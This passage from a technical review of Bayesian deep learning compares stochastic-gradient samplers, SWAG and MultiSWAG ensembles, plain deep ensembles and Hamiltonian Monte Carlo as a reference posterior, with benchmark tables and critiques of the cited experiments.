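The remedy is to rescale the weights so that the gradient noise has the same variance in every direction. If the noise has covariance V = LLᵀ, the new coordinates are θ′ = Lᵀθ, and the gradient noise has identity covariance in these coordinates. V is too big to estimate for a large network, so the practical version, pSMILE, uses one standard deviation per weight, estimated with moving averages. It also treats the scaling as constant within each step and omits a correction for how the scaling changes with the weights, as Li and colleagues did in preconditioned SGLD.

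Sommer and colleagues ran the microcanonical samplers in the same bias test as SGLD and SGHMC, tuning each method's step size for the lowest bias. The table gives the scores on one of the test's three ten-dimensional distributions, a Gaussian whose variances range from 0.01 to 100, with added noise larger than the gradient.

| Gradient noise | SGLD | SGHMC | Microcanonical | Microcanonical, preconditioned |
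|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 0.033 | 0.095 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Different for each weight | 0.184 | 0.186 | 0.245 | 0.038 |
| Correlated across weights | 0.189 | 0.235 | 0.502 | 0.055 |
| Varying with position | 0.328 | 0.331 | 0.157 | 0.093 |

For a Gaussian, a score of 0.502 corresponds to a typical error of about 100% in the estimated variance, and a score of 0.055 to about 33%. The full-gradient sampler's score of 0.0001 corresponds to about 1.4%. Preconditioning therefore removes most of the bias but leaves far more than a full gradient would.

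The advantage was smaller on a distribution with curved valleys. With correlated noise, preconditioning lowered the score from 0.265 to 0.070, close to SGLD's 0.074. With noise that varied with position, preconditioning didn't help (0.048 without it and 0.052 with it). On the Gaussian with correlated noise, making the noise heavy-tailed raised the preconditioned sampler's score from 0.055 to between 0.078 and 0.126, still below SGLD's score with ordinary noise.

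Sommer and colleagues compared the minibatch samplers with MILE on small regression networks, using ten chains for each method. The table gives the log predictive density, where higher is better.

| Method | Airfoil | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| MILE, full gradients | 0.665 | 2.204 |
| SGHMC, same number of steps | −0.176 | 0.062 |
| pSMILE, same number of steps | 0.438 | 1.666 |
| SGHMC, same number of data passes | 0.177 | 1.063 |
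| pSMILE, same number of data passes | 0.633 | 2.018 |

They conclude that pSMILE fully closes the gap to MILE when both make the same number of passes through the data. This holds for the airfoil data but not for the energy data, where a gap of 0.19 remains, about three times the larger of the two standard deviations.

They also report that a single chain moved between the peaks of a mixture of 25 Gaussians about as well as cyclical SGLD. This test was much easier than the 25-peak example of Zhang and colleagues because each peak had ten times the variance, so the density halfway between neighboring peaks was 38% of its value at a peak's center.

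### A tuner based on energy errors

At a fixed step size, both the plain and the preconditioned sampler diverged on a ResNet-7 with 428,000 weights, while SGHMC stayed stable. Sommer and colleagues therefore adjust the step size during the run. Exact motion conserves energy, so any change in energy during a step, ΔE, measures the numerical error of that step. After each step, the tuner

1. updates moving averages of the mean and standard deviation of |ΔE|;
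2. fits a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers, to these two values;
3. undoes the step if |ΔE| is above the 98th percentile, returning to the previous weights and setting the momentum to zero;
4. raises the step size by 2% if |ΔE| is below the 3.3rd percentile and lowers it by 2% if |ΔE| is above the 93.3rd.

The published formulas swap the shape and scale of the gamma distribution. The software probably has them in the right order, since it undid 2.3% of steps on the language model and 1.8% on the ResNet-18, close to the intended 2%.

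Undoing extreme steps is essential. Without this rule, a ResNet-18 ensemble ended at 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing. But the rule doesn't control bias as a Metropolis-Hastings correction does. The threshold is based on the sampler's recent errors, so the tuner undoes about 2% of steps whether those errors are small or large. The rule therefore stops a chain from diverging but doesn't detect when all of its errors are too large.

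The tuner made the sampler less sensitive to its starting step size on the language model, which has 10.8 million weights and predicts text one character at a time. With four chains and a step size of 0.0002, perplexity (lower is better) was 4.26 for SGHMC, 4.30 for pSMILE and 4.45 for the plain ensemble. At ten times that step size, perplexity rose to 10.9 for SGHMC but only to 4.45 for pSMILE.

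pSMILE was more sensitive to step size on a vision transformer, an image classifier built from the same kind of layers as a language model. Its log loss was 0.893 at a step size of 0.10, 0.771 at 0.15 and 1.059 at 0.20. The plain ensemble's was 0.986.

### Symmetric minibatch sweeps

Paulin and colleagues reduce minibatch bias by changing the order of the batches. Their sampler, SMS-UBU, follows the continuous process behind SGHMC. Each step first moves the weights for half a step without the gradient, and this motion can be solved exactly. It then applies one full gradient push to the velocity and moves the weights without the gradient for another half step. This symmetry cancels the largest part of the error from finite steps.

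The sampler also divides the dataset into random minibatches and uses them in order, then in reverse. Suppose there is no friction and two minibatches have gradient errors that change the velocity by +1 and −1. After the forward sweep, the velocity error is back to zero, but the weights have moved one unit too far. The backward sweep applies −1 and then +1, which moves the weights back by one unit and again leaves no velocity error. Two forward sweeps in the same order would have moved the weights two units too far.

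Paulin and colleagues prove that for a convex energy the resulting bias is proportional to the square of the step size, whereas independent minibatches give a bias proportional to the step size. In a test on a one-dimensional Gaussian, ordinary shuffling without the reversed sweep did about as well, although that example had only two minibatches. On a logistic regression, a version with a Metropolis-Hastings correction needed a step size 100 times smaller to reach essentially the same calibration, which supports Sommer and Rügamer's view that strict correction isn't worth the extra computation.

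Neural networks don't have a convex energy, so Paulin and colleagues change the distribution they sample. They start each chain at an SWA solution θ* and add a penalty,

U*(θ) = U(θ) + ‖θ − θ*‖²/(2ρ²),

with walls that keep every weight within 6ρ of its starting value. In most experiments ρ² was 1/50. The prior variance was 1, so a weight that the data do not constrain should have a posterior variance of 1, but here its variance is about 0.02. Chains started near the same solution soon agreed on the training loss, which shows that they mixed well within this small region but not that they covered the posterior.

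The experiments also don't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires a friction of at least √(8M), where M is the largest curvature of the energy. The penalty alone contributes a curvature of 50, so the friction would have to be at least 20, but Paulin and colleagues used about 7.

The experiments compared ensembles of equal size on three image tasks, using networks with 0.9 to 1.6 million weights. SMS-UBU gave slightly better accuracy than ensembles of SWA networks and clearly better log loss and calibration, but it took 60 epochs per member instead of 20. It also beat SGHMC and cyclical SGHMC with the same number of epochs. Those two samplers ran without the penalty that keeps samples close to the SWA solution, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the symmetric sweeps.

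### Results on larger networks

Sommer and Rügamer's position paper cites these three results as evidence that sampling matches or beats strong baselines at scale. The table lists log losses.

| Network and data | Baseline | Sampler | Baseline log loss | Sampler log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (11.2 million weights), CIFAR-10 | 8 networks | pSMILE, 8 chains | 0.303 | 0.260 |
| Vision transformer (22 million), Imagenette | 4 networks | pSMILE, 4 chains | 0.986 | 0.771 |
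| Wide CNN (73 million), CIFAR-10 | 1 SWA network | SMS-UBU, 1 chain | 0.562 | 0.309 |

Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In the first two rows, the ensemble has as many members as the sampler has chains, but the budgets differ. Each of the eight ResNet-18 chains supplied 100 samples, so the sampler averaged 800 networks and the ensemble averaged eight. The sampler also used about 2.1 times as much training computation, enough to train an ensemble of about 17 networks.

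Most of the improvement on the ResNet-18 came from using several networks. One trained network had a log loss of 0.439, and the full method reduced it to 0.260. Eight plain networks reached 0.303, about three-quarters of that reduction, while a single pSMILE chain of 100 samples reached 0.355. The individual networks were also weak for this architecture, which left more room for averaging to help. A single one classified 85.4% of the test images correctly, compared with about 95% for the ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained.

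The gain isn't specific to microcanonical dynamics. Cyclical SGLD, started from trained networks in the same way, had a log loss of 0.258 on the ResNet-18, tying with pSMILE, and 0.782 on the vision transformer, slightly worse than pSMILE. Sommer and Rügamer's table doesn't include these cyclical results.

The large difference in the last row is between one network after 30 epochs and the average over a chain that ran for 60 more. Three separately trained SWA networks would have used the same 90 epochs, but Paulin and colleagues didn't measure ensembles of this network. Accuracy rose only from 89.4% to 89.8%, so most of the gain is in the confidence of the predictions. The SWA network was poorly calibrated, with a slightly higher log loss than ordinary training (0.548), and temperature scaling might have corrected part of this without further training.

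*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) comes closer to a fair test. It studies networks that learn from many datasets to make predictions for a new table of data in one pass. It started SGHMC and pSMILE chains from each member of a deep ensemble and compared the methods using the same amount of compute for prediction. The plain ensemble gave most of the attainable gain, with no sampler settings to tune.

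### Sampling instead of restrictive approximations

Sommer and Rügamer argue that researchers should explore the posterior with samplers instead of refining methods that force it into a simple shape, such as a Gaussian with independent weights. They want methods tested on networks with hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of weights, where sampling is feasible and the results matter in practice. They think toy models are too small to be informative and models with billions of weights allow only crude approximations.

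They answer the objection that no one can tell whether a chain has reached its stationary distribution by arguing that sampling is an approximation too, and that its flexibility gives better predictions in many cases. They answer the objection that simpler approximations will always scale at least as well by arguing that the better predictions are worth having because training takes a similar amount of computation.

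Both replies depend on sampling predicting better with similar compute. Sommer and Rügamer have a stake in this, since they helped develop MILE and SMILE, and two of the four results in their main table come from their own experiments. The fourth result concerns part of a large language model. They also report that sampling beat variational training and the Laplace approximation on the ResNet-18 in both log loss and accuracy. Among methods built around a single network, however, Laplace had the highest accuracy (89.2%, against 88.6% for pSMILE), though its log loss was worse (0.453 against 0.355).

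The variational baseline, IVON, had a log loss of 1.616, nearly four times that of ordinary training. Shen and colleagues found that IVON outperformed SGD on larger tasks, so its high loss here is probably due to poor settings rather than a limit of the method. The evidence supports sampling as a strong option for networks of this size, but it does not show that Gaussian methods are obsolete.

### Storage and prediction

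Sommer and Rügamer regard prediction as the main practical obstacle once sampling is computationally feasible. The 800 ResNet-18 samples take up about 36 gigabytes, and each new input needs 800 forward passes, 100 times as many as the plain ensemble needs. Running the passes in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

They recommend saving most or all samples to disk and choosing among them later, because keeping only every hundredth sample discards information regardless of its value. The ResNet-18 experiments, however, kept only every hundredth sample. Saving all 10,000 steps from each of the eight chains would have taken about 3.6 terabytes, mostly for nearly identical networks.

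They propose compressing the samples after the run. A method might select a small, informative subset, weight the samples unequally, or train a generative model that produces new network weights. They also call for shared collections of posterior samples on which researchers could compare such methods.

For the largest models, they answer the storage objection by noting that any organization able to train one can afford to store several copies. The computation needed for prediction remains a problem, since a model with many users would have to run every stored copy for every request.

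## Several basins: ensembles of Gaussians against plain deep ensembles

One can fit a Gaussian around each trained network instead of running a chain from it. The combined distribution covers several basins and some of the region around each solution. The natural comparison is with a plain deep ensemble, which has one network per basin, because the computation spent on the Gaussians could train more networks instead. The Gaussians mostly do better in tests with one to five networks, but in ensembles of ten or more, the plain networks usually predict better on data similar to the training data.

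### Why separate runs end in different basins

Two runs on the same data differ in their starting weights and in the order of their minibatches. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) varied these one at a time in *Deep Ensembles* and found that each makes the final networks predict differently. The starting weights matter more, though minibatch order has a larger effect at high learning rates, where gradient noise is stronger.

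A network settles into its basin early in training. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) uses an earlier finding that copies of a partly trained network stay in one basin if they separate late enough, even when each then sees the data in a different order. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, the copies had to share about the first 40 epochs to stay in one basin.

One test of whether several networks share a basin is to mix their weights in random proportions and compare the mixture's accuracy with the networks' own. Five independently trained ResNet-20s classified 93.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly on average, but mixtures of their weights were 71.7 percentage points less accurate, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The five networks therefore lie in different basins.

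Networks in different basins can compute the same function. For example, a network with two hidden units, v₁ReLU(w₁x) + v₂ReLU(w₂x), outputs |x| when w = (1, −1) and v = (1, 1). Swapping the units gives w = (−1, 1), which produces the same output for every x but lies 2.8 away in weight space. Halfway between these settings, w = (0, 0) and the output is always zero. A layer of 512 units has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ orderings, all of which give the same function, so two networks can be far apart, with high loss along the straight line between them, and still make the same predictions.

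Some researchers conjecture that these reorderings account for all the separate basins of sufficiently wide networks. If so, reordering the neurons of independently trained networks would bring them all into one basin. Lion and colleagues tried this with the five ResNet-20s, matching the neurons of four networks to those of the fifth. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy lost by mixing fell from 71.7 to 25.8 points, and to 14.6 points when they aligned all the networks with one another. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 68.2 to 41.0 points. Reordering did not merge the basins of these fairly small networks. Even if it had, the ensemble's predictions would have stayed the same, because reordering moves a network's weights without changing its function.

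Curves of low loss also join independently trained networks. Fort and colleagues built one by starting from points along the straight line between two solutions and minimizing the training loss from each. Accuracy stayed nearly constant along the resulting path, but the networks along it made different predictions from those at its ends, which also differed from each other. A connected region of low loss can therefore contain functions that disagree, and two distant basins can contain the same function.

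### Disagreement within one run and between runs

Fort and colleagues compared predictions for three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They also trained one of them, a ResNet-20, on CIFAR-100, and a larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Snapshots from one run mostly agreed on the labels, while networks from different initializations had nearly perpendicular weight vectors and disagreed far more often.

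They also sampled networks around a single solution using dropout, random directions, a diagonal Gaussian and a low-rank Gaussian. Less accurate networks disagree more because they make more mistakes, so they compared disagreement at equal accuracy and calculated two reference values for it. Suppose a trained network has 90% accuracy on a ten-class task and a sampled one has 85%. The two would disagree on 5.6% of the images if the sampled network were the trained one with some predicted labels changed at random, and on 23.3% if their mistakes were unrelated. Independently trained networks had a better combination of accuracy and disagreement than any of the four sampling methods, and the gap widened with harder tasks and larger networks.

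The difference was largest on unfamiliar data. Fort and colleagues showed CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), which belong to none of the training classes, and measured the disagreement among five networks from each source. Their measure is proportional to predictive diversity.

| Source of the five networks | Disagreement on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
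| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Snapshots of one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian (rank 5) | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

The Gaussian results may understate how well a tuned SWAG performs. Fort and colleagues fitted their Gaussians to the end of ordinary training, after the learning rate had fallen, rather than to a run with a constant learning rate, as SWAG does. They also found that three cycles of cyclical SG-MCMC gave less varied functions than three separate training runs.

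Sampling around each solution further improved an ensemble of independently trained networks. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, and Fort and colleagues observed that it shrinks when the individual networks reach better solutions.

### MultiSWAG

Wilson and Izmailov turned this combination into a method called MultiSWAG. It trains K networks from different random starts, fits a SWAG Gaussian around each and gives all the Gaussians equal weight. *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) gives the resulting distribution as

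q(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ N(θ; θ̂ₖ, Σ̂ₖ),

where θ̂ₖ and Σ̂ₖ are the mean and covariance from run k. The model average includes the same number of samples from each Gaussian. If every covariance shrinks to zero, only the K means remain, which gives an ensemble of SWA networks. Wilson and Izmailov call this version MultiSWA. It needs no more passes at prediction time than a deep ensemble of the same size.

They tested MultiSWAG and MultiSWA with a PreResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 images corrupted in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. MultiSWAG drew 20 networks from each Gaussian. With only a few training runs, it had a lower log loss than a deep ensemble with the same number of runs. As the number of runs grew to ten, its advantage remained clear only on heavily corrupted images. MultiSWA also beat the deep ensemble, so part of the gain came from the averaged centers.

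Wilson and Izmailov also studied double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a network gets wider. They trained ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-100 after randomly reshuffling 20% of the labels. Ordinary training showed a pronounced hump in the error, SWAG reduced it, and MultiSWAG with ten runs removed it. The comparison did not include a plain ensemble, so it does not separate the effect of the Gaussians from that of averaging ten independently trained networks.

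Maddox and colleagues (2019) compared ensembles of Gaussians with plain deep ensembles, using a PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100. In their main results, a single network trained with SGD had a log loss of 0.947.

| Networks trained | Plain SGD | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.947 | 0.6595 |
| 3 | 0.6922 | 0.6178 |
| 5 | 0.6478 | not reported |

One SWAG model had a lower log loss than three SGD networks and came close to five. Three SWAG models did better than five SGD networks with three-fifths of the training. A single SGD network was badly overconfident, and averaging corrects much of that, so going from one run to three lowered the log loss by 0.255 for SGD but by only 0.042 for SWAG. Training a few more networks therefore provides much of the same benefit as fitting a Gaussian to one. At 30 samples per Gaussian, the three SWAG models also need 90 passes for each prediction, compared with five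 for the five SGD networks.

### Ensembles of up to 20 networks

*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to larger ensembles, again on the four datasets of images, sentences and molecules. The researchers trained 30 networks in each setting and drew 30 random combinations of them for each ensemble size from 2 to 20. They took 200 samples in total from each ensemble of Gaussians, the same number as from a single Gaussian, so each member of a 20-member ensemble contributed ten.

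Five methods were ranked by log predictive density, from 1 (best) to 5, and the ranks were averaged over the tasks. With one network, SWAG had an average rank of 1.4 and ordinary training 4.6. With five members the two were close, at 2.4 for SWAG and 2.7 for the plain ensemble. With 20 members the plain ensemble ranked first at 2.2, followed by the SWA ensemble at 2.6 and SWAG at 3.1. Ensembles based on last-layer Laplace fits also fell behind the plain ensemble.

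The log losses for two of the tasks show how large the differences are.

| Members | CIFAR-100, small Wide ResNet: plain | SWA | SWAG | CIFAR-10, large Wide ResNet: plain | SWA | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 1.002 | 0.960 | 0.215 | 0.191 | 0.146 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.876 | 0.863 | 0.161 | 0.160 | 0.136 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.134 | 0.141 | 0.130 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.128 |
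| 20 | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.772 | 0.120 | 0.130 | 0.127 |

With 20 members, the plain ensemble beats SWAG by 0.017 on CIFAR-100 and 0.007 on CIFAR-10. These gaps are small compared with the improvement from adding members, but much larger than the reported standard errors. Those errors are somewhat too small, because two ensembles of 20 drawn from the same 30 networks share about 13 of them. On the molecule task, by contrast, SWAG beat the plain ensemble (3.382 against 3.356, where higher is better), but the SWA ensemble, which has no Gaussian spread, scored 3.424.

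These results agree with those from 2019, which stopped at five networks. At equal training time, the newer comparison is even less favorable to SWAG. Each small Wide ResNet took 100 epochs to train and another 100 to collect snapshots, so one SWAG model takes as much training as two plain networks, not counting the search for a learning rate. On CIFAR-100, two plain networks (0.885) beat one SWAG model (0.960), and 20 plain networks (0.755) beat ten SWAG models (0.782). The large network took 200 epochs to train and only 25 to collect snapshots, and one SWAG model (0.146) beat two plain networks (0.161). SWAG is therefore a good use of training time when the snapshot run is short and there is only enough compute for a few networks.

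### Why the Gaussians stop helping

On CIFAR-100, the log loss of a plain ensemble with K members is close to 0.742 + 0.280/K, and that of a SWAG ensemble is close to 0.762 + 0.198/K. Each formula matches all five table entries to within 0.003. The first term is the limit for a very large ensemble, and the second is the part that averaging over more basins removes. Sampling within each basin shrinks the second term but raises the limit by 0.020, so SWAG has the lower loss only up to about four members. The SWA ensemble has nearly the same limit as the plain one, so SWAG's higher limit comes from the spread of the Gaussians, not from their centers.

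Underconfidence is a likely reason for the higher limit. The researchers tuned SWAG's learning rate separately for each network to maximize its validation score. On CIFAR-100, a single SWAG model was 74.4% accurate with a calibration error of 2.0%, so its average confidence was at most 76.4%. Averaging the members' predictions cannot raise average confidence, because the highest class probability in an average is never larger than the average of the members' highest probabilities. But it raised accuracy to 79.4% with 20 members. The ensemble's confidence was therefore at least 3 points too low, and its measured calibration error was 7.9%, compared with 4.9% for the plain ensemble. Networks from ordinary training start out overconfident, so averaging can lower their confidence more before the ensemble becomes underconfident.

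Jordahn and colleagues tested several explanations. Drawing more than 200 samples made no difference. Weighting the Gaussians to maximize validation performance gave almost exactly equal weights, so unequal weighting would not have helped. Shrinking all the covariances by a common factor improved the log predictive density in nearly every case. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate width gave ensembles of five and ten members that beat both the original SWAG ensemble and the plain one, but the benefit faded as the ensembles grew. This supports tuning the Gaussians together for the ensemble, which the researchers suggest as future work.

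Other possible causes are harder to test. Gaussians and last-layer fits may be too crude, or the prior over the weights may be poor. In either case, the result would be evidence against these approximations, but it would not show that averaging over the true posterior within each basin is useless.

Plain networks also need less storage. A rank-100 SWAG Gaussian takes as much space as 102 copies of the network, so 20 Gaussians take as much as 2,040 copies. Drawing the 200 samples in advance and discarding the Gaussians would reduce this to 200 copies, still ten times as much as the plain ensemble. Each prediction would also still take ten times as many passes.

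### How many samples to draw from each basin

In *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging*, Holodnak and Wollaber tested whether several snapshots from each basin are better than one. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 in ensembles of 1 to 16 networks, repeating each experiment five times. After the usual decreasing learning rate schedule, they continued each run for ten epochs at a small constant rate. They then compared keeping only the last snapshot from each run with keeping all ten.

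Using one snapshot or averaging ten gave almost the same Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, where lower is better). Both did at least as well as ordinary training, and much better for two of the architectures when the runs started separately, so the extra epochs improved each network. Sampling only the last layer, with a variational fit or a Markov chain, also gave little or no gain. Adding networks from new basins improved the score in every setting.

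Holodnak and Wollaber suggest that their methods for sampling within a basin produced too little variety and that a larger learning rate might produce more. The results of Jordahn and colleagues give reason not to expect much improvement from that, because SWAG's learning rate was tuned and large ensembles still did better without SWAG's spread. In some settings, calibration error was lowest at about three networks and then rose, as it would if larger ensembles became underconfident.

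### Familiar and shifted data

Extra spread lowers confidence on every input. This helps on unfamiliar inputs, where networks are often wrong, and hurts on familiar ones that they classify correctly. Jordahn and colleagues found this trade-off when they measured how well each ensemble's uncertainty separated test data from unfamiliar data, such as SVHN for the image networks. Small ensembles of Gaussians beat plain ensembles on both familiar and unfamiliar data. With 10 or 20 members, the ensembles of Gaussians were still slightly better at detecting unfamiliar data but usually had worse log loss on familiar data.

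Using several networks also helps whether or not a Gaussian is fitted around each one. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) finds that networks trained equally well on familiar data can differ greatly in how well they detect unfamiliar inputs, depending on the random seed. An ensemble makes the result depend less on any single run.

Artificial corruptions are a limited test of changed conditions. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues used six datasets from WILDS, a collection in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that occur in practice, such as new camera locations or satellite images from later years. They built an ensemble version of each single-basin method, including SWAG, dropout, Laplace and variational training.

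On the image tasks, ensembles were much more accurate than single models, while adding a Gaussian or dropout to each member gave only a small further gain. The ensembles were also less confident, which improves calibration only if the single models are overconfident. When the single models were already well calibrated, their ensembles tended to be underconfident, as in the CIFAR-100 example. For fine-tuned image networks, however, MultiSWAG was more overconfident than a plain ensemble, even though a single SWAG model was better calibrated than a single ordinary network.

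On two text tasks with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, ensembles were no more accurate than single models and almost never better calibrated. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members ended in the same basin because they all started from the same pretrained weights. Shared starting weights can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned image networks also shared their pretrained weights, except in the last layers, and their ensembles did help. The training data, the architecture or the amount of change during fine-tuning may also matter.

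### Whether more disagreement improves predictions

Lion and colleagues tested whether the networks that disagree most make the best ensemble by building ensembles of five ResNet-20s that all lie in one basin. For each ensemble, they copied one partly trained network and trained the copies on differently ordered data. Another version adds distillation, in which each copy also learns to imitate the predictions of a network from a different basin. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100.

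| Ensemble of five | Average member (%) | Ensemble (%) | Gain from averaging (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different basins | 73.4 | 78.2 | 4.7 |
| One basin | 73.5 | 75.9 | 2.4 |
| One basin, with distillation | 75.3 | 77.6 | 2.2 |
| Different basins, with distillation | 75.2 | 78.4 | 3.2 |

Without distillation, networks from different basins gained about twice as much from averaging as equally accurate networks from one basin, which is direct evidence that disagreement between basins is useful. With distillation, the single-basin ensemble came within 0.6 points of the ordinary deep ensemble. Lion and colleagues conclude that one basin contains enough variety to match several. But distillation did not increase the gain from averaging, so the improvement came from better individual networks.

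The control experiment partly addresses this objection. Distillation improved members from different basins about as much as members from one basin, but their ensemble improved by only 0.3 points because averaging added less. Within one basin, distillation improved the members without much loss of useful disagreement. The experiment shows that a strong single-basin ensemble exists, but finding it required first training networks in the other basins. Ordinary snapshots from one run at a constant learning rate reached only 75.0%. The gap was also larger for vision transformers on a harder dataset, where the distilled ensemble reached 42.3% and the deep ensemble 44.1%.

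Disagreement can hurt an ensemble if it makes the members worse. Abe and colleagues found that training large networks to disagree raised the members' own losses by more than averaging could recover. Widening a SWAG Gaussian involves the same trade-off, because the sampled networks disagree more but are worse on average than the network at the center. With one basin, the added disagreement outweighs the loss in quality. With 20 basins, the members already disagree without losing accuracy, so the Gaussians add little new disagreement, while their samples are just as inaccurate as with one basin.

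## Comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a reference posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the usual reference for judging how well an ensemble matches the Bayesian prediction. It computes every gradient on the full dataset and applies the Metropolis-Hastings correction, so it avoids the gradient noise and discretization error that bias minibatch samplers.

### Simulated motion and the decision to accept

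HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle and gives them a momentum m, with one entry per weight. The total energy is

H(θ, m) = U(θ) + ½‖m‖².

Each iteration has three stages.

1. Draw a new momentum from a standard normal distribution.
2. Simulate the motion with many small "leapfrog" steps of size Δ. Each step changes m by −(Δ/2)∇U(θ), moves θ by Δm, and changes m by −(Δ/2)∇U(θ) again, using the gradient at the new position.
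3. Apply the correction by accepting the end point (θ′, m′) with probability min(1, exp(H(θ, m) − H(θ′, m′))).

Exact motion would keep H constant, so the third stage would accept every proposal. Rejections happen only because the steps are finite.

For one weight with U = θ²/2, starting at θ = 0.5 with momentum 1, the exact path reaches θ = 1 with momentum −0.5, and its total energy stays at 0.625. Three leapfrog steps covering the same time end at θ = 1.027 with momentum −0.501, where the total energy is 0.653. HMC accepts this move with probability exp(−0.028) ≈ 0.97.

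That path lasts a quarter of an oscillation, which makes successive samples independent if the posterior is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction. Each weight then oscillates with period 2πσ, and after a quarter of a period its displacement from the center is σ times its initial momentum, regardless of where it started.

*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a poor trajectory length or step size in HMC leaves the samples highly correlated or causes too many rejections, and that larger networks are more sensitive to both settings.

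### The reference run of 2021

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on two types of network that people use in practice. The first was a ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The second was a CNN-LSTM, which combines convolutional and recurrent layers, for classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

They replaced batch normalization and left out data augmentation to keep the posterior well defined, since random changes to the images would make the posterior density random. They also used a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, which raised the acceptance rate. They used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images, a number that divides evenly among 512 TPUs (Google's processors for neural networks).

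They set the trajectory length to a quarter of an oscillation, using the standard deviation of the prior for σ. The samples supported this choice, since most weights varied about as much in the posterior as in the prior. For the ResNet-20, this meant 70,248 steps per sample at a step size of 10⁻⁵, each requiring a gradient over all the training images. In a test of 50 iterations, the average acceptance probability was 72% at this step size and 22% at 10⁻⁴.

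The CIFAR-10 experiment used three HMC chains from different random starts, discarding 50 samples from each chain and keeping 240. This took about 61 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for one ordinarily trained network. Each sample took about an hour, so each chain took about 12 days. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* calls it the largest HMC experiment ever completed on a Bayesian neural network.

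Averaging the HMC samples gave higher accuracy and lower log loss than a deep ensemble of 50 networks on all three datasets. The individual samples often disagreed sharply. For some test images, certain samples gave the correct class a probability near 1 and others near 0.

### Agreement and total variation

Izmailov and colleagues compared the averaged predictions of cheaper methods with those of HMC, using two scores. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which both methods rank the same class first. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the test inputs:

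(1/n) Σᵢ ½ Σⱼ |p_HMC(j | xᵢ) − p(j | xᵢ)|.

The total variation distance between two predictions ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. For example, if HMC predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and another method predicts (0.5, 0.45, 0.05), the methods agree on the class, and the total variation is ½(0.1 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.15.

The table gives the results for ResNet-20. The corrupted images cover 16 types of corruption at five strengths, as in the MultiSWAG tests. The top row compares one HMC chain with the average of the other two, which shows how well a method as good as another HMC chain could score. All methods sampled at temperature 1.

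| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | Agreement, corrupted (%) | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 89.64 | 94.01 | 0.074 | 70.91 | 86.00 | 0.133 |
| SGD, one network | 83.44 | 85.48 | 0.190 | 71.04 | 72.01 | 0.334 |
| Deep ensemble, 50 networks | 88.49 | 91.52 | 0.115 | 76.99 | 79.29 | 0.220 |
| Variational, diagonal | 86.45 | 88.75 | 0.136 | 75.40 | 75.47 | 0.245 |
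| SGLD | 89.32 | 91.54 | 0.110 | 78.80 | 77.99 | 0.214 |
| SGHMC | 89.38 | 91.98 | 0.109 | 78.20 | 78.98 | 0.203 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.63 | 92.67 | 0.099 | 76.43 | 80.93 | 0.194 |
| Cyclical SGHMC, preconditioned | 87.46 | 90.96 | 0.111 | 73.42 | 79.65 | 0.205 |

The deep ensemble and SGLD are about equally close to HMC. On clean images, their agreement with HMC is almost identical, and SGLD has a slightly lower total variation. On corrupted images, the deep ensemble has higher agreement, and SGLD again has lower total variation. (The paper's text reports a lower total variation for deep ensembles on clean images, but its table shows the opposite.) Both methods are clearly closer to HMC than the variational fit, a diagonal Gaussian around one solution.

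Cyclical SGHMC comes closest to the HMC reference. On clean images, it closes 78% of the gap in total variation between a single SGD network and a second HMC chain, compared with 65% for the deep ensemble and 47% for the variational fit.

SGD is 6.2 percentage points less accurate than HMC, so the two must choose different classes on at least 6.2% of the images. They differ on 14.5%, so the accuracy gap accounts for less than half of the disagreement.

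SGD, the deep ensemble and the variational fit were all more confident than HMC, while SGLD was slightly less confident. SGLD's calibration curve was closer to HMC's than the ensemble's was, but the ensemble was better calibrated because HMC was underconfident.

These results apply to much longer runs than most people would use. The SG-MCMC chains ran for 10,000 epochs each, and the deep ensemble took 25,000 in total. Zhang and colleagues ran cyclical SGHMC for only 200 epochs on CIFAR, and the table does not show how close such a short run comes to the posterior.

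### SWAG against the same reference

SWAG is missing from that table. Izmailov and colleagues included it only in a comparison of test scores on small regression datasets, where HMC usually did better.

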